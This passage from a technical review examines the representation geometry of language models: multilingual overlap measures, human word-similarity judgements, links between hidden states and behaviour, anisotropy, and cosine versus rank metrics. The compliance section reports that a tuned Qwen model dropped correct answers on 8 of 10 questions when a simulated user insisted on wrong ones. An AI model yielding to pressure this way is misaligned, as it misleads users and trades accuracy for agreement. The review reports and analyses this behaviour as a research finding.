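The mixture score fails because it depends on the highest-variance directions. At the layer where it peaks in Qwen3, SmolLM3 and the larger BLOOM models, it keeps only two components, and the earlier classifier results show that these contain almost no information about a token's language. If ten languages are indistinguishable in these two components, a token fits its own language best only one time in ten, and the mixture score is 0.90. Qwen3-8B scores 0.90 and SmolLM3 scores 0.89, which is what one would expect if the measure had discarded the information about language.

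The opposite error occurs with XGLM. XGLM-4.5B transfers much better than OPT-6.7B but gets the same mixture score, because XGLM's variance is spread over more than a thousand components, in which a classifier can still tell the languages apart.

The few high-variance directions that remain after centring are a more likely cause of CKA's failure than the shared direction of the hidden states. Holmström and colleagues attribute the failure to the shared direction inflating CKA, but they centre the vectors before computing it, which removes any common offset. Chance agreement may also contribute, because it rises with effective dimension and could raise the scores of OPT, whose variance is widely spread. The choice of layer does not explain the failure, since using each model's highest CKA gives a correlation of only 0.12 with transfer.

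ILO depends only on which tokens are close together, so a few extreme tokens can dominate the variance without changing ILO much. Centring changed a model's peak ILO by at most 0.010. When the researchers computed ILO from sentence averages instead of tokens, centring changed it by up to 0.127, as one would expect if averaging makes vectors more anisotropic.

### Multilingual structure after tuning

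Holmström and colleagues also measured tuned versions of BLOOM, Qwen3 and SmolLM3. The largest change was in BLOOMZ-560M, the tuned version of the smallest BLOOM model, whose mixture score rose from 0.21 to 0.84. That jump is misleading because two components already held 90% of the variance in the base model. The number needed for 98% fell from 20 to 2, but a modest change in the variance could have caused that drop.

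The change in ILO is better evidence that tuning brought the languages closer together. ILO rose from 0.25 to 0.37 in BLOOMZ-560M and by 0.09 to 0.15 across the BLOOMZ sizes. In Qwen3 and SmolLM3, it changed by no more than 0.03. CKA and ANC hardly changed in any family. The study did not test transfer in the tuned versions, so we can't tell from it whether the higher overlap made BLOOMZ better at using what it had learned in English.

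### Human judgements of word similarity

*Cat, Rat, Meow* (Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2025) compared 32 language models, 17 base and 15 tuned, with human judgements of word similarity. For each of 2,539 triplets, at least 17 people chose which of two words was closer in meaning to an anchor word. A model's choice was the word whose hidden state had the higher cosine similarity to the anchor's, and the paper counted how often this matched the majority of people. For "cat", most people chose "meow" over "rat", but every base model chose "rat".

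On average, one person agreed with the majority 82% of the time. The hidden states of many small models, at their best layer, agreed with it nearly as often. The table compares these hidden states with the answers the tuned models gave when asked the question directly.

| Model | Base, hidden states | Tuned, hidden states | Tuned, answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 66% | 80% | 44% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 66% | 79% | 79% |
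| Minitron 4B | 59% | 78% | 67% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 78% | 80% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 82% | 82% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 77% | 79% | 70% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 77% | 82% | 83% |

Model size had no consistent effect on results from the hidden states, and the best base model was OpenELM-450M, at 82%. But the models' answers improved greatly with size, and the smallest Qwen and Llama models answered no better than guessing. A small model's hidden states can therefore contain information about similarity that the model fails to use in its answers.

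The effect of tuning is harder to interpret. With this many triplets, each percentage has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so the one-point rise in Llama 3.1 could be noise, but the rises in Qwen 2.5 and Minitron are too large for that. In Qwen 2.5, agreement rose from 66–67% to 78–80% at all four sizes tested. Yet Jeong found an RSA score of 0.975 between the base and tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which suggests that tuning barely rearranged its emotion concepts.

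The two studies used different words and layers, so both results may be right. A few large coordinates may also distort the cosines in the base versions, and tuning may reduce their influence. Repeating the triplet test with those coordinates set to zero would distinguish a change in word meanings from a change in scale.

The models also differed in how agreement changed across layers. In OpenELM-1.1B, it rose almost steadily until the last third of the network. In base Gemma 2 2B, it had two peaks, and tuning flattened this pattern in the Gemma 2 models. No single depth would therefore suit every model family.

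The models matched people's majority choices better than they matched people's uncertainty. Linhardt and colleagues compared how strongly people agreed about each triplet with how clearly the model's cosines favoured one word, and the correlation was below 0.4 in every model.

### A model's choices and its hidden states

Schiekiera and colleagues also compared their eight models' hidden states with the same models' behaviour in two word-association tasks. In the forced-choice task, the model was given one of the 5,000 nouns with 16 candidates and picked the two most related to it. Each noun had 313 such trials, which paired it with every other noun once. In the free-association task, the model produced five words related to a given noun, and each noun was repeated 126 times. The two tasks took over 17.5 million trials.

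The researchers counted two nouns as similar in behaviour if they led to similar sets of responses. They then calculated Pearson's correlation between these similarities and the cosines between centred hidden states, over 500,000 pairs of nouns. The table gives averages over all layers, models and extraction prompts. FastText is an older method that gives each word a fixed vector.

| Source of the word similarities | Correlation with hidden states |
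|---|---|
| Average of the other seven models' hidden states | 0.74 |
| Forced choice | 0.43 |
| FastText word vectors | 0.20 |
| Free association | 0.18 |
| BERT hidden states | 0.11 |

Other models' hidden states predict a model's geometry better than its own choices do. Schiekiera and colleagues note that forced choice recovers 58% as much as the other models' hidden states, but this is the ratio of the correlations. Forced choice explains about a third as much variance ($0.43^2 / 0.74^2 = 0.34$).

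Most of what behaviour reveals about a model is common to many models, so behaviour usually adds only a little information specific to that model. For nouns left out of the fitting, the other models and the two sets of older vectors explained an average of 56.9% of the variance in similarities. Adding both kinds of behaviour raised this to 58.7%. The largest gain was 15.9 percentage points, for Gemma 2 9B with hidden states averaged over ordinary sentences.

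Free association may do badly because it is noisier. Models could answer with any word, so two related nouns often shared few responses. Running each task twice and correlating the results would show how much noise limits both scores.

### Opposite behaviour with similar emotion geometry

Jeong looked at behaviour less closely tied to word meaning. The tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B differed sharply on two tests of compliance. In the first, the model answered a factual question correctly, and a simulated user then insisted on a wrong answer for five turns. Qwen gave in on 8 of 10 questions and Llama on 2. In the second, the models had to answer in a set form, such as exactly three sentences. Llama complied more, scoring 0.85 against Qwen's 0.61.

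Their emotion RDMs nevertheless had a Spearman correlation of 0.813. This is slightly below the average of 0.834 for the five families outside Gemma-3, although Jeong describes it as slightly above. Jeong concludes that differences in compliance arise in later processing that uses a shared emotion representation.

Even a single pair can show that two models may behave very differently under pressure and still share about as much emotion geometry as other pairs do. The difference in giving in is unlikely to be due to chance, even with ten questions each (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.02). The difference in following formats is less certain, because Jeong left out formats that a model couldn't produce at all, leaving six tasks for Qwen and eight for Llama.

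One pair of models can't establish that emotion geometry and compliance are unrelated. That would require comparing many pairs to see whether models with similar geometry tend to behave more alike. A correlation of 0.813 also leaves a third of the variance in ranks unshared, and a difference relevant to compliance could lie there. The result doesn't show where in the network compliance arises, since Jeong measured only how each model arranges descriptions of emotions. A more direct test of the conclusion would record hidden states while the user applies pressure and check whether they predict when each model complies.

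### Whether anisotropy does harm

Much of the work on anisotropy treats it as a defect to remove. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that several studies improved results on sentence similarity and retrieval by making embeddings more isotropic. It also cites Ait-Saada and Nadif (2023), who found that greater isotropy does not necessarily improve text clustering, and Mickus and colleagues (2024), who argue that isotropy conflicts with the properties that make clusters distinct.

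A model that separates a few categories very clearly will look anisotropic by any measure based on variance. For example, two equal-sized groups of vectors in 100 dimensions, each with a variance of 1 in every direction, have a combined IsoScore of 1 if their centres coincide. Moving the centres six standard deviations apart separates the groups almost perfectly, but it adds variance in only one direction, which lowers the IsoScore to 0.59. At twenty standard deviations, the IsoScore is 0.03.

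Rudman and Eickhoff (2023), in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, tested how isotropy affects performance by changing it during training. They fine-tuned three small encoders (BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT) on nine language tasks, adding a term to the training objective that raised or lowered a version of IsoScore. Performance tended to fall as isotropy rose. Lowering isotropy beat ordinary fine-tuning in 21 of the 27 model-task combinations, tied in one and lost in five.

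The gains were small, averaging about 0.35 points on scales of 0 to 100. Some of the gain may come from extra tuning, because the researchers chose the strength of the new term and one other setting separately for each task, and ordinary fine-tuning has neither of these settings. The experiment provides stronger evidence that forcing isotropy on a trained model does harm than that increasing anisotropy helps. Rudman and Eickhoff caution that the result may not hold for isotropy imposed from the start of pretraining.

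They also tried an older method that penalises high mean cosine similarity. It moved the average vector towards zero but left the variance as concentrated as before, with an IsoScore of at most 0.007. Earlier gains from subtracting the mean may therefore have had nothing to do with isotropy in the sense of evenly spread variance.

*Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* examines the claim that collapsed geometry makes small models deteriorate late in training. It compares Pythia-14M with a new model whose configuration differs only in how the layers apply attention. In Pythia, prediction error rose late in training as the effective rank of the output matrix fell sharply. The new model showed neither change. Another version, trained with smaller batches, ended with a much lower effective rank and still did not deteriorate, although its training run was shorter.

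A low effective rank is therefore not enough to cause the decline. When the researchers compressed models to lower numerical precision, however, those with the most collapsed output matrices lost the most accuracy. These results concern the output matrix and models far smaller than most of those discussed here, so they don't rule out harm from anisotropic hidden states in larger models. But in the study by Holmström and colleagues, Qwen3 and SmolLM3 transfer best between languages while having some of the most anisotropic hidden states, which makes serious harm unlikely.

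### When to use cosine and when to use ranks

Anisotropy can cause problems when comparing a model's vectors by cosine even if it doesn't harm the model itself, as with the large coordinates in Gemma-3. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* measured this problem in 19 text encoders, from small sentence models to 7-billion-parameter language models. It compared cosine with 18 other similarity measures on seven datasets of sentence pairs.

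In the ten encoders with well-spread variance, the best alternative to cosine similarity improved the correlation with the datasets' labels by only 0.001 on average. In the nine where a single coordinate held more than 1% of the variance, it improved the correlation by 0.055, from an average of 0.324 for cosine. GPT-2, which has 41% of its variance in one coordinate, gained the most, at 0.148. Qwen2.5-7B gained 0.067. The share of variance in the largest coordinate had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the gain. Mean cosine predicted the gain less well than this share did on a linear scale (0.69 compared with 0.95).

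To test the cause, the study removed the ten leading principal directions from each encoder. In the nine encoders with concentrated variance, cosine's correlation with the labels rose to 0.417 and the alternatives' advantage over cosine shrank by 87%. Removing ten random directions shrank it by only 10%. In the encoders with well-spread variance, removing the leading directions made cosine slightly worse, because those directions carried useful information. Researchers should therefore check how concentrated the variance is before removing leading directions.

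The best alternative ranks the coordinates within each of the two vectors and correlates the ranks, so the largest coordinate has the same effect however large it is. RSA ranks the distances only after they have been computed, so it can't remove the distortion from a dominant coordinate. Researchers could build the RDMs from rank-based distances instead, but the score would then change when the axes are rotated.
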